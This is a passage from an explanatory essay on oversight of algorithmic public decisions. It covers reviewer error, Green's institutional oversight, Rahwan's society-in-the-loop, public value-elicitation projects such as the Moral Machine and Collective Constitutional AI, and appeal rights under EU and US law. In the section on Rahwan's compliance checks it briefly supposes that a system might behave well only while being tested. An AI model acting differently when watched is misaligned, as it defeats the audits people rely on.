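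A better tool can make its reviewers perform worse. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters with higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Replacing the benefits tool with one that made 500 wrong refusals instead of 3,000 would probably still be an improvement, but the caseworker might well catch a smaller share of them.

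### Evidence from working offices

Studies of people doing their actual jobs give somewhat more favourable results. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, recruiters first saw a list of AI-recommended candidates. They could work through it and then search a database of over 180,000 CVs, or skip straight to the search. The database hid candidates' names, photographs and gender.

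Kaya and Bogers measured gender fairness by comparing how often qualified men and qualified women made each list. By this measure, recruiters searching alone produced fairer lists than the AI did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who worked through the recommendations first and then added their own candidates.

The recruiters chose whether to consult the recommendations for each vacancy, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. Those choices, rather than the combination of human and AI, might explain some of the difference. Kaya works for Jobindex, the company under study. About 41% of the people in the database had stated their gender, the researchers inferred it for another 36%, and the rest were unknown. Fair lists also don't show that the decisions were correct, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired.

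Even so, unlike the Joint Research Centre's professionals, these recruiters could look at more than a hundred CVs for a job and go beyond the list they were shown. A caseworker who can only accept or reject a tool's refusals has far less room to improve on the tool's decisions.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied overrides at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. An algorithm gives them a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

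In this study, officials caught real errors under ordinary working conditions, probably because they had other information about the family to compare with the score. But a "wrong" score here means one that the software had miscalculated. Staff who notice a miscalculated score might still miss one that was calculated correctly but rests on a bad rule, and most of the 3,000 wrong refusals may rest on bad rules.

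### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) drew a bleak conclusion from the evidence then available. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of risk assessment in the United States, including the Allegheny tool. He used "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a prediction or decision.

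Green explains why this kind of oversight appeals to lawmakers. Officials who deal directly with the public, such as judges and welfare staff, must treat everyone by the same rules but also respond to each person's circumstances, and these demands conflict. Requiring an algorithm for consistency and a human reviewer for discretion seems to meet both demands. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

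He objects that these policies let agencies use a tool as long as someone oversees it, while most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. The requirement then protects nobody, but it reassures the public about tools that deserve more scrutiny. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software supplier can blame the employee who was overseeing the tool.

The field evidence weakens the claim that people cannot do the job, since the Allegheny staff did at least part of it, but it weakens the rest of the argument much less. A law that accepts any human reviewer as a safeguard, without requiring evidence that the reviewer makes a difference, approves ineffective arrangements along with effective ones.

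Green would allow governments to use algorithms only under what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify this in writing. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency must also produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves the decisions people make. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and may not use the algorithm until it has passed public review and received democratic approval.

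This moves the burden of proof. At present, critics of the benefits tool have to show that the caseworker is failing. Under Green's scheme, the council would have to show beforehand that caseworkers decide better with the tool than without it. Otherwise, it could not use the tool.

Approval also has weaknesses. A council majority that wants to cut spending could approve the tool despite good evidence of 3,000 wrong refusals. If the council approves the tool only once, before it has refused anyone, the arrangement is static in the sense used here. The supplier may later update the software or the caseworkers may get busier, and the evidence in the justification may then no longer describe the process that residents approved.

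### Designing oversight for fallible reviewers

Laux also assumes that overseers are unreliable, but he wants to design institutions that account for this. His paper on institutionalised distrust borrows from democratic government, which limits officials' powers and lets others check them, so that it does not depend on their being wise or honest. He derives six principles for AI oversight. The benefits office examples below are not his.

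- **Justification:** a caseworker gives reasons for accepting a refusal as well as for overturning one.
- **Periodical mandates:** the people who audit the tool lose their posts after a fixed term unless the council reappoints them.
- **Collective decisions:** several people, rather than one, decide difficult files.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** the office that reviews refusals cannot also choose the supplier or set the savings target.
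- **Justiciability and accountability:** an applicant can challenge the overseer's conduct in court, and someone answers for failures.
- **Transparency:** the council publishes how often caseworkers override the tool and why.

The voting rule affects how much collective decisions help. Suppose three caseworkers review each file independently, and each catches 20% of wrong refusals while wrongly overturning 2% of correct ones. If two of the three must agree to override, they catch only about 10% of wrong refusals, or 312 of the 3,000. If any one of them can override, they catch about 49%, or 1,464, and wrongly overturn about 410 of the 7,000 correct refusals. A single caseworker who became suspicious enough to catch a similar number would wrongly overturn about 790.

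That improvement takes three times the staff hours and disappears if the reviewers are not independent. Three caseworkers who look at the same screen, without the payslips, will tend to miss the same mistaken refusals. Shared preferences do not cancel out either. A panel of German bankers who all slightly favour Germans would favour them more consistently than any single member.

Testing reviewers before the tool goes live could reveal such problems. A council could take 200 closed files in which a careful investigation has settled who was entitled, including 60 wrong refusals. It could then mix them into the caseworkers' normal workload. Comparing the decisions of the tool alone, the caseworkers alone and the two together would show whether review improves them.

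The sample needs to be large. If caseworkers caught 12 of the 60 wrong refusals, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 600 wrong refusals, the margin would shrink to about 3 points. The council would also need to repeat the test, since reviewers change with experience, as Kuhl and Bush's participants did within 60 decisions. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also argues, on legal grounds, for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works. Without such assessment, oversight could even leave the people affected worse off.

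A test lasting a few days would miss how reviewers respond once the work becomes dull. In the three-month study of university tutors, Faas and colleagues found that overseeing the learning assistant was manageable but repetitive. Tutors called it "tedious" and "like a chore", and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. The researchers then changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' earlier criticisms.

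Some of the new features helped. Tutors valued choosing which conversations to read, and discussing odd cases gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight felt more competent afterwards. But seven also rated the work's connection to other people as unchanged or lower, perhaps because the features made them notice what was missing. Faas and colleagues measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so the idea that more satisfying oversight is also more accurate remains a reasonable guess.

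The tutors also complained that they did not know what the assistant was supposed to do. One realised they had treated the same thing as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. After six weeks the tutors mostly described this as a matter of personal judgement, but after twelve they were asking for common guidance. One suggested that tutors and students discuss the goal for the AI's behaviour together.

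### What better review could repair

A council could fix several of these failures without changing who has power over the tool. The most promising change is to give caseworkers information that the tool lacks, because without it they can do little except guess. The Allegheny staff seem to have used such information to catch miscalculated scores. The council could also allow overrides only when they rest on such information. That would suit a tool that is usually more accurate than its reviewers, but it would stop caseworkers from acting on a well-founded hunch.

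Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre asked for feedback. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an official summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The caseworker would then learn which of the refusals they had accepted later proved wrong, including some that nobody appealed.

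Some biases are visible only across many files, so caseworkers will not expose them by trying harder. Someone has to compare refusal rates for different groups, in both the tool's proposals and the final decisions. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, an audit of the fair model alone would have shown that it ignored nationality, but not that the German professionals still preferred Germans.

Better review cannot settle what the tool is for. The banker who thought that a bank exists to make money overlooked nothing on his screen. More training in spotting bias might have made him better at recognising discrimination but no more willing to stop it. Likewise, if the benefits office judges caseworkers by how much money they save, they may see exactly whom the tool is refusing and still approve the refusals.

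The two lending models raise the same problem. Always following the generic model would have brought in about 120 points per loan, and always following the fair one about 115. Somebody has to decide whether ignoring gender and nationality is worth losing about five points per loan. Anti-discrimination law settles part of this question for banks. Where the law leaves the choice open, a reviewer can apply the answer more or less accurately once it is chosen, but has no particular right to choose it for everyone else.

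## The public sets the system's aims: society-in-the-loop

If reviewers have no particular right to choose a system's aims, someone else must. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) argues that society as a whole should choose them. He summarizes society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. In political philosophy, a social contract is the agreement by which people consent to a government that protects their rights. Rahwan extends the idea to the groups that an algorithm affects.

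In Rahwan's account, a human operator notices and corrects a system's misbehaviour and answers for any harm. That is enough when everyone wants the same outcome. A pilot can supervise the autopilot, for example, because passengers, crew and airline all want the plane to land safely. But when an algorithm controls millions of self-driving cars, a setting that makes passengers safer may put pedestrians at greater risk, and an operator cannot find the right balance by watching the system more closely. Rahwan wants society to agree on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and on which groups get the benefits and which bear the burdens.

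As with the autopilot, hardly anyone objects to the benefits tool's basic aim, which is to pay the people who are entitled and refuse the rest. But when the evidence is incomplete, people disagree about whether the tool should risk paying someone who isn't entitled or refusing someone who is.

### Articulating, negotiating and checking

Rahwan divides the work into three tasks, the first of which is to articulate values. He writes that lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting moral hazards but cannot always state their expectations in terms that engineers can use. For example, a programmer can implement "never refuse someone over a single missing document" much more directly than "treat claimants with dignity". To find out what people value, Rahwan suggests design methods that build values in, surveys that present large numbers of people with dilemmas, and automated analysis of reactions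 on social media, though this last method would mostly capture the values of people who post.

The next task, negotiating trade-offs, begins with measuring the harm to people who had no part in the decision, such as pedestrians hit by a car whose owner paid for passenger safety. Someone then has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Rahwan compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent every accident but make driving pointless, so regulators look for a balance and adjust it as they learn. AI makes this harder because developers have many more settings to choose from, and a system that learns can drift away from the trade-off its programmers intended.

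He describes two ways to negotiate. Computational social choice uses a formula to combine people's stated preferences, as an election does. The other approach is to work out what rational people would accept if they did not know which position they would occupy. Rahwan cites Leben's proposal to program cars as if the person choosing could turn out to be either the passenger or the pedestrian, which favours the option with the least bad worst case. In the benefits example, someone who could be either a claimant or a taxpayer would probably worry more about losing the rent money than about a slightly higher tax bill. But this approach does not give the public control, because a philosopher could reach that conclusion without consulting residents.

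Finally, someone has to check that the system complies. Rahwan would judge systems by their behaviour, because discrimination often arises from how an algorithm interacts with data and is hard to see in the source code. An auditor could send a hiring tool invented applications and compare the results. But a system might behave well only when someone is testing it, like the cars whose software cheated emissions tests. Rahwan therefore asks for continuous monitoring under real conditions, partly by other programs.

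Rahwan also considers the objection that the public does not know enough. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued that nobody can be informed about every policy question, so public opinion should serve only to check the use of power. Rahwan finds merit in this but replies that experts cannot dictate what a society should value. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, similarly argues that citizens need not choose accuracy metrics or training data but should help decide which values a system embodies. In the benefits example, experts could estimate how many wrong refusals each setting of the tool would cause, and residents could decide how much a wrong refusal matters.

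### How a value choice sets the tool's threshold

Suppose that the tool estimates the probability, p, that each applicant is ineligible. Let c_R be the cost of a wrong refusal and c_G the cost of a wrong grant, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A refusal is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_R. A grant is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_G. Refusing is the cheaper option when

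(1 − p) × c_R < p × c_G

Adding p × c_R to both sides gives c_R < p × (c_R + c_G). The tool should therefore refuse when

p > c_R / (c_R + c_G)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.8 if a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong grant.

If 1,000 applicants each have a 70% chance of being ineligible, a tool with a threshold of 0.5 refuses all of them, and about 300 of the refusals are wrong. With a threshold of 0.8, the tool pays all of them on the same evidence, and about 700 of the payments are wrong.

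A caseworker who reviews single files cannot settle the ratio, which is how many mistaken payments are as bad as leaving one family without rent money. A payslip might show that an applicant's chance of being ineligible is 10% rather than 70%, but it doesn't help set the ratio. If every caseworker used a private ratio, two applicants with identical evidence could get different answers. Nobody could work out the right ratio from years of overrides, which would reveal only the ratios caseworkers had used.

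The ratio also involves both agreements that Rahwan wants. It weighs support for people in need against careful spending, and it divides the burden of mistakes between applicants and the residents who fund the benefit. The formula depends on the accuracy of the tool's probabilities, and it uses a single ratio for everyone. Whether a wrong refusal should count for more when the applicant has children is a further value choice.

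### Three attempts to collect public values

Rahwan had already helped to build a tool for asking the public, an online game called the Moral Machine that began in 2016. Players chose whose lives a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The possible victims differed in traits such as age, gender and fitness, and some were animals. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Inside Science says these took 18 months to gather, and Vice says more than two million people took part. Players generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

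The players were volunteers, so even a large number of them may not represent the world's population. MIT News reports that 130 countries each had at least 100 responses, which means about a hundred other countries and territories had fewer. Awad and colleagues found three major clusters of countries with different moral preferences. They hoped the results would contribute to global principles for machine ethics, but the game gave players no authority over any car. A manufacturer would still have had to decide whose answers to use and whether saving the young before the old was acceptable.

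In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) criticised research of this kind because answers about hypothetical dilemmas are difficult to translate into working systems. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched donations by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest recipient saved volunteers time but favoured wealthier areas, where many donors were, while choosing the neediest could mean longer drives.

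Twenty-three people helped design an algorithm over a year, though only 15 completed every individual session. They came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, based on facts such as travel time and local poverty, and software fitted a model to those choices. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules, then picked whichever represented them better, the fitted model or the one based on their rules.

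For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, a model's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its third gets none. The option with the most points across all the models ranks first. A staff member sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

Participants also said how much each group's votes should count. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on average, they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Participants gave staff the largest share because they thought staff knew the operation best, so three employees held almost half the votes. The people who ate the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues let staff at the recipient organisations represent them, partly because these clients knew little about the delivery process and the charity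 did not have their contact details. A benefits office that copied this arrangement might consult welfare advisers but not claimants.

When the researchers tested the algorithm on historic data, it distributed donations more equitably than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* lists continuing work on the same approach with an international food rescue organisation. This suggests that the method was used beyond the first study, but it doesn't show whether the original participants ever updated their models.

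The third project concerned a chatbot. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to supply the principles. They recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

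Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group likely to agree with it:

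group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group was likely to agree.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", but the cut-off was stricter than majority rule. Suppose 95% of a group containing two-thirds of the participants support a statement, but only 40% of the other group do. About 77% of all participants support the statement, yet it scores only 0.38 and fails. The cut-off protects only the groups that the software identifies, so disabled people spread across both groups, for instance, could still be outvoted.

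The cut-off also tends to remove the statements people disagree on most. Both groups would probably accept "The tool should explain its refusals." But they might disagree on "One wrong refusal is as bad as four wrong payments", and the cut-off would then remove it, even though Rahwan wanted a social contract for that kind of question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not settle how to weigh conflicting principles and left those trade-offs to the model.

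Even so, public input made a difference when the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. However, nobody had directly measured whether it obeyed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that the question was still open.

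Huang and colleagues report a single round of public input. For future work, they suggest showing participants examples of the model's behaviour and letting them deliberate together. They do not describe a way for the same public to revise the constitution after seeing how the model behaved.

### When preferences cannot be combined

Even people with clear and sincere views may not produce a clear collective choice. Suppose the council asks three equally large groups of residents whether the tool should pay doubtful applications, refuse them, or hold them until staff have investigated.

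| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Pay | Investigate | Refuse |
| Residents worried about false claims | Investigate | Refuse | Pay |
| Residents worried about delay and staff costs | Refuse | Pay | Investigate |

Two of the three groups prefer paying to investigating, two prefer investigating to refusing, and two prefer refusing to paying. Whichever option the council picks, two-thirds of residents would prefer another. If the council holds two votes in sequence, the order determines the winner. A first vote between paying and investigating leads to refusal, while a first vote between refusing and paying leads to investigation.

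A Borda count produces a tie here, because each option receives three points. Giving one group extra votes would break the tie, but residents would first have to agree on which group deserved them. Every aggregation method involves choices like this, and the official or researcher who makes them has power over the result.

The problem is easier if residents vote only on the cost ratio. Suppose five residents want ratios of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10, and that each resident, given two numbers on the same side of their own, prefers the closer one. The middle value, 4, then beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote, because at least three of the five prefer it to any lower number and at least three prefer it to any higher one. The council could set the threshold at 0.8 without encountering a cycle. Those who wanted 1 or 10 would still disagree with the result, but they could see how the council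 reached it.

### When people change their answers

Lee and colleagues inferred people's moral preferences from their choices between two options. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes this method as popular, including for decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. The method relies on people giving roughly the same answer when asked again.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this by repeating some comparisons between kidney patients across several sessions. Participants did not always choose the same patient. The stability of their answers was related to response time and, more strongly, to how difficult they found the comparison. A council should therefore be especially careful with answers about hard cases, where it probably most wants guidance.

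Small changes in residents' views could affect many applicants. If residents gave a ratio of 4 to 1 in March and 2 to 1 in April, the threshold would drop from 0.8 to about 0.67. If 600 applicants a year fell between those two numbers, whether they got the benefit would depend on the month when the council ran its survey.

Asking the same people several times would show how much their answers vary, but the council should not treat all variation as noise. One volunteer in the food project noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing her own scoring rule, she decided that size should not matter, then answered new questions to retrain her model. Averaging her early and late answers would have lost what she had learned. Residents' views could also change more lastingly through experience with the tool, for example if they discovered that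 wrong refusals were leading to evictions.

Combining people into groups can lose information too. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) collected individuals' preferences over two weeks and found that models of individuals performed better than models of groups. The council may still need one ratio for everybody, but it should not assume that every resident prefers a ratio close to it.

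### Does the proposal assume one society and ask it once?

Ohren and colleagues argue more broadly that society-in-the-loop often assumes a single, coherent society with shared values and may simply reflect existing power structures. They add that standard versions focus on gathering input and do little to support ongoing deliberation.

The first part of this criticism is hard to reconcile with Rahwan's paper. He defines the problem as balancing the competing interests of stakeholders, including those who govern through algorithms. The diagram of his model that Ohren and colleagues reproduce even labels the stakeholders as having conflicting interests and values. But Rahwan does invite the criticism when he writes of embedding the values of "society, as a whole" and the "general will", and when he says that society must agree on trade-offs without explaining what should happen if it cannot.

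The three projects also recorded disagreement. The Moral Machine found clusters of countries, the food project gave each participant a separate model, and Huang and colleagues scored agreement within each opinion group. The worry about existing power is better founded. Participants in the food project gave the most votes to the charity that already ran the service. In the chatbot experiment, the researchers removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. That decision was technically reasonable, but it let the system's existing design limit what the public could ask for.

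Rahwan's theory and the practice differ more on whether the public is consulted only once. He writes that human values and AI constantly change together, and gives the example of smartphones altering what people accept about privacy. He wants tools to "program, debug and maintain" the algorithmic social contract. He also compares society's role to public feedback on laws, which is slower than an operator's feedback on individual decisions but continues after a single consultation.

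Rahwan's continuous monitoring checks only whether the system follows the choices the public has already made. It would reveal that the benefits tool was refusing people at a probability of 0.6 when residents had chosen 0.8, but not that residents had since come to prefer 0.9. Someone would have to ask them again, and Rahwan does not specify who could demand this or how often it should happen. He also does not set out a procedure for residents to reject the tool altogether, which Green's requirement of prior democratic approval would allow.

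Society-in-the-loop requires some stability. Auditors can check compliance with an agreement only if it stays in force for a while, and the fundamental rights that Rahwan wants it to identify would protect few people if each new survey could remove them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also argues against continuous debate about values, because it would compete with parliament for legitimacy, and prefers a citizens' body that meets at regular intervals.

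By contrast, Rahwan's argument does not require a single round of input, a fixed group of participants or a list of questions that only the developers can change. These features are static only in practice, and a council could avoid them by letting residents revisit the ratio, the questions and the rules for taking part. But his proposal does not oblige the council to do so. The council could survey residents once, set the threshold at 0.8 and monitor the tool faithfully for ten years without learning that residents had changed their minds.

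## People affected challenge decisions and systems

Contestation is a challenge by affected people, or by others on their behalf, to a decision, the system behind it or the use of that system. If the caseworker upholds the cleaner's refusal, the cleaner can object without waiting for the council's next survey. People who contest a decision choose which issue to raise, and it may be one the council overlooked or would rather avoid, whereas a caseworker reviews the files the office supplies and residents in a survey answer the council's questions.

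The cleaner could challenge three things. The narrowest is her own refusal, which is wrong because one employer reported her wages late, and her payslips are enough to show this. She could also challenge the income rule because it catches honest people with several employers. She would need figures on other applicants to show that, and the council has these, but she does not. Or she could argue that the council should not use a tool to propose refusals at all. That is an argument about law or politics, and someone who has never applied for the benefit could make it too.

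At least one regulator has accepted a complaint about a system from a person whose data had not yet been processed. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Beslissing ten gronde 56/2026* (2026) concerns a Dilbeek resident who complained about the municipality's system for a permit zone. The authority's investigators found that he had a concrete enough interest to complain. In October 2024 the authority's inspector-general ordered the municipality to suspend the processing.

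### From the letter to the remedy

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a model by Lyons and colleagues for challenging a single decision. After the system decides, the organisation tells the person about the decision and that they can contest it, explains the decision, provides a way to start a challenge, and reviews the case. Somebody must also decide beforehand what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review applies.

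Dutch parking enforcement is a large, recent example of these stages. Cities send out camera cars that read the number plates of parked cars, and software checks the plates against a register of payments and permits. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, estimates that at least 40 municipalities use the camera cars and issue three to five million fines a year with them. A person always checks the case before the fine goes out, usually from a desk, but the authority estimates that more than 10% of the fines are wrong. The reviewers have less information than an officer in the street would. According to DutchNews.nl's *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026), the scanners cannot detect that someone is unloading a car, and a disabled permit behind the windscreen is not automatically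 linked to the number plate.

People need to know that there is something to contest before they can challenge it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that most parking fines contain little or no information about the role of the camera car and its algorithms, so motorists cannot know that an algorithm was involved. The fines also arrive by post, so a driver who misunderstands a rule can get several before the first letter comes. A ticket left on the windscreen would have warned them the same day.

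The person then needs reasons. If the cleaner's letter gave both income figures and their dates, she would know which payslip to send. Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on public systems that people can dispute, argues that people should get not only an explanation of how a system reached its result but also a justification of why the result is good. For the cleaner, the explanation is that two figures differ. The justification would have to include why that difference is a good enough reason to withhold rent money. She might accept that the figures differ and still have a strong case against withholding the money for that reason.

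An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal also needs standing, which is the right to bring the challenge. She normally has it for her own case. It matters more whether a welfare adviser or a tenants' group can act for her, since some of the people least able to cope with a refusal would also struggle most to write an appeal.

Submitting a challenge takes time, documents and sometimes money. Amsterdam has a website where motorists can see the camera car's photographs and object within six weeks. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens criticises municipalities for setting very short payment deadlines and for not suspending payment when somebody objects. If a municipality repeats the same mistake, a motorist can then have to pay several incorrect charges at short notice.

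Whoever reviews the challenge must be able to reach a different decision, so they need the same authority and extra information that the caseworker needed. Alfrink reports the argument that software cannot handle such a challenge alone, because computation can show how a decision was made but not why it was right.

If the challenge succeeds, the remedy could be a reversal, a new decision or compensation. The cleaner would want the missed payments. She would also need the council to correct the income record, or the tool may refuse her again next year for the same reason.

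### How many errors do appeals correct?

In the benefits example, 2,400 wrong refusals remain after the caseworker reviews the tool's proposals. Suppose that 10% of the people wrongly refused appeal, and half of them succeed. The table shows one way this could happen, using invented shares at each stage.

| Stage | Share who get this far | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused after the caseworker's review | | 2,400 |
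| Understand the letter and know that they can appeal | two-thirds | 1,600 |
| Suspect that the refusal is wrong | half | 800 |
| Can find the documents they need | 60% | 480 |
| Appeal before the deadline | half | 240 |
| Win | half | 120 |

No single stage looks especially bad, but only 5% of the people wrongly refused get their money. If reviewers made no mistakes, 120 more would get it. The council could help as many people by ensuring that everyone with the right documents appeals on time, for instance by providing a form that the office has already filled in. In either case, more than 2,000 wrong refusals would stand.

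The appeals may be much more useful as evidence. Suppose that out-of-date wage data causes half of the tool's wrong refusals, through the income rule and others. About 60 of the 120 successful appeals would then have the same cause. If an official notices this and has the data corrected, the tool will propose 1,500 fewer wrong refusals next year. If a caseworker still catches 20% of the wrong refusals, the number reaching applicants falls from 2,400 to 1,200, and the other 1,200 applicants don't have to appeal.

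The number of successful appeals is an unreliable measure of how many mistakes are corrected. NL Times reports a survey of 18 Dutch municipalities by the newspaper De Telegraaf, in which people appealed against 18% of camera-car fines and the municipalities withdrew about half of those. The withdrawn fines made up about 9% of all fines, close to the data protection authority's estimate that over 10% are wrong. However, several municipalities said that many of the withdrawn fines had gone to motorists who were at fault but had extenuating circumstances. Some of the withdrawals were therefore acts of leniency, and an unknown number of wrongly fined motorists paid without appealing.

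Success rates also vary between cities. The magazine LINDA., citing the broadcaster NOS, reports that Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% of objections to camera-car fines, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. The Hague may issue fewer mistaken fines, judge objections more strictly or receive more weak ones, but the percentages alone are not enough to tell which. DutchNews.nl puts the share of motorists who "stay the course" and get their fine annulled at 40% to 62%, but does not make clear whether this is a share of everyone wrongly fined or only of those who objected.

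The Dutch government corrected a similar misreading of ordinary traffic fines after a newspaper counted successful appeals as proof of more than 100,000 wrong fines. The government replied, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that many of the 430,365 appeals in 2018 came from lease and rental companies. In many of these cases, someone had committed the offence, but the appeal succeeded because the driver, rather than the company, had to pay.

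In the benefits example, the office issues 9,260 refusals after the caseworker's review, of which 2,400, or about 26%, are wrong. If 1% of the correctly refused applicants also appeal and all of them lose, the office receives 309 appeals and 39% succeed. If 10% of them appeal, it receives 926 and only 13% succeed. The share of wrong refusals is the same in both cases, so a council that wants to know its error rate has to check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody contested.

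The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends measuring the false discovery rate, which is the share of issued fines that are wrong. Municipalities had often cited the accuracy of their number-plate recognition instead, but a camera can read every plate correctly and still contribute to a wrong fine, for example when there is a valid disabled-parking card in the car.

Appeals may also be valuable to people who lose them. Alfrink reports Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues' view that being able to contest a decision gives people a voice and makes the process seem fairer, particularly to those with little power. But people can feel fairly treated even when an error goes uncorrected. Amsterdam's legal department telephones people who have started an appeal to make them feel heard, look for another solution and offer them the chance to withdraw. These calls presumably resolve some problems faster than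 a judge would, but they may also lead some people with good cases to give up.

A council could separate the two effects with an experiment. It could send the usual letter to a random half of its refused applicants and send the other half a letter with the income figures and a prepared appeal form. It would then survey how fairly people in each group felt treated and count how many wrong refusals each group got reversed. If only the fairness scores rose, the new letter would have made people feel more fairly treated without getting more mistakes corrected.

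### What the law lets people contest

European law covers most of the stages, but in several separate acts. Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when an organisation makes a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented. The organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automated decision, as it would for most public benefits, that statute must provide suitable safeguards. The cleaner's position would therefore depend heavily on national law, and on whether the caseworker's review was substantial enough to take her case outside Article 22.

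The EU Court of Justice strengthened the right to reasons in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but a description of how far different data would have changed the result could be. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must see the information and weigh the competing interests. For the cleaner, a useful explanation might be that the tool would have proposed payment if her tax record had been up to date.

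Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation, even if a human made the final decision. It applies when the decision relied on an AI system for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, and had legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Applicants may have to wait until December 2027 for this right, since the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to the authority that supervises the market, even if no decision has affected them. Neither article gives the cleaner a right to have her refusal reversed.

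The rules for online platforms are more detailed, though the smallest platforms are exempt. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge, and may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, but that body cannot impose a binding settlement.

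In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets consumers dispute errors in their credit files. The credit reporting agency must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it cannot verify. This right covers only the data, so a lender can still refuse the loan after seeing the corrected file.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's classification for comparing such rights. A contestation rule sets details such as deadlines in advance, while a contestation standard establishes only the right and leaves the details to later decision-makers. Some rights are purely procedural, and others also specify the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. Article 22(3) is a procedural standard, and Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is closer to a rule. A standard can adapt to very different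 organisations, but it would let the council decide the details of how people challenge its own decisions.

### Designing systems that people can dispute

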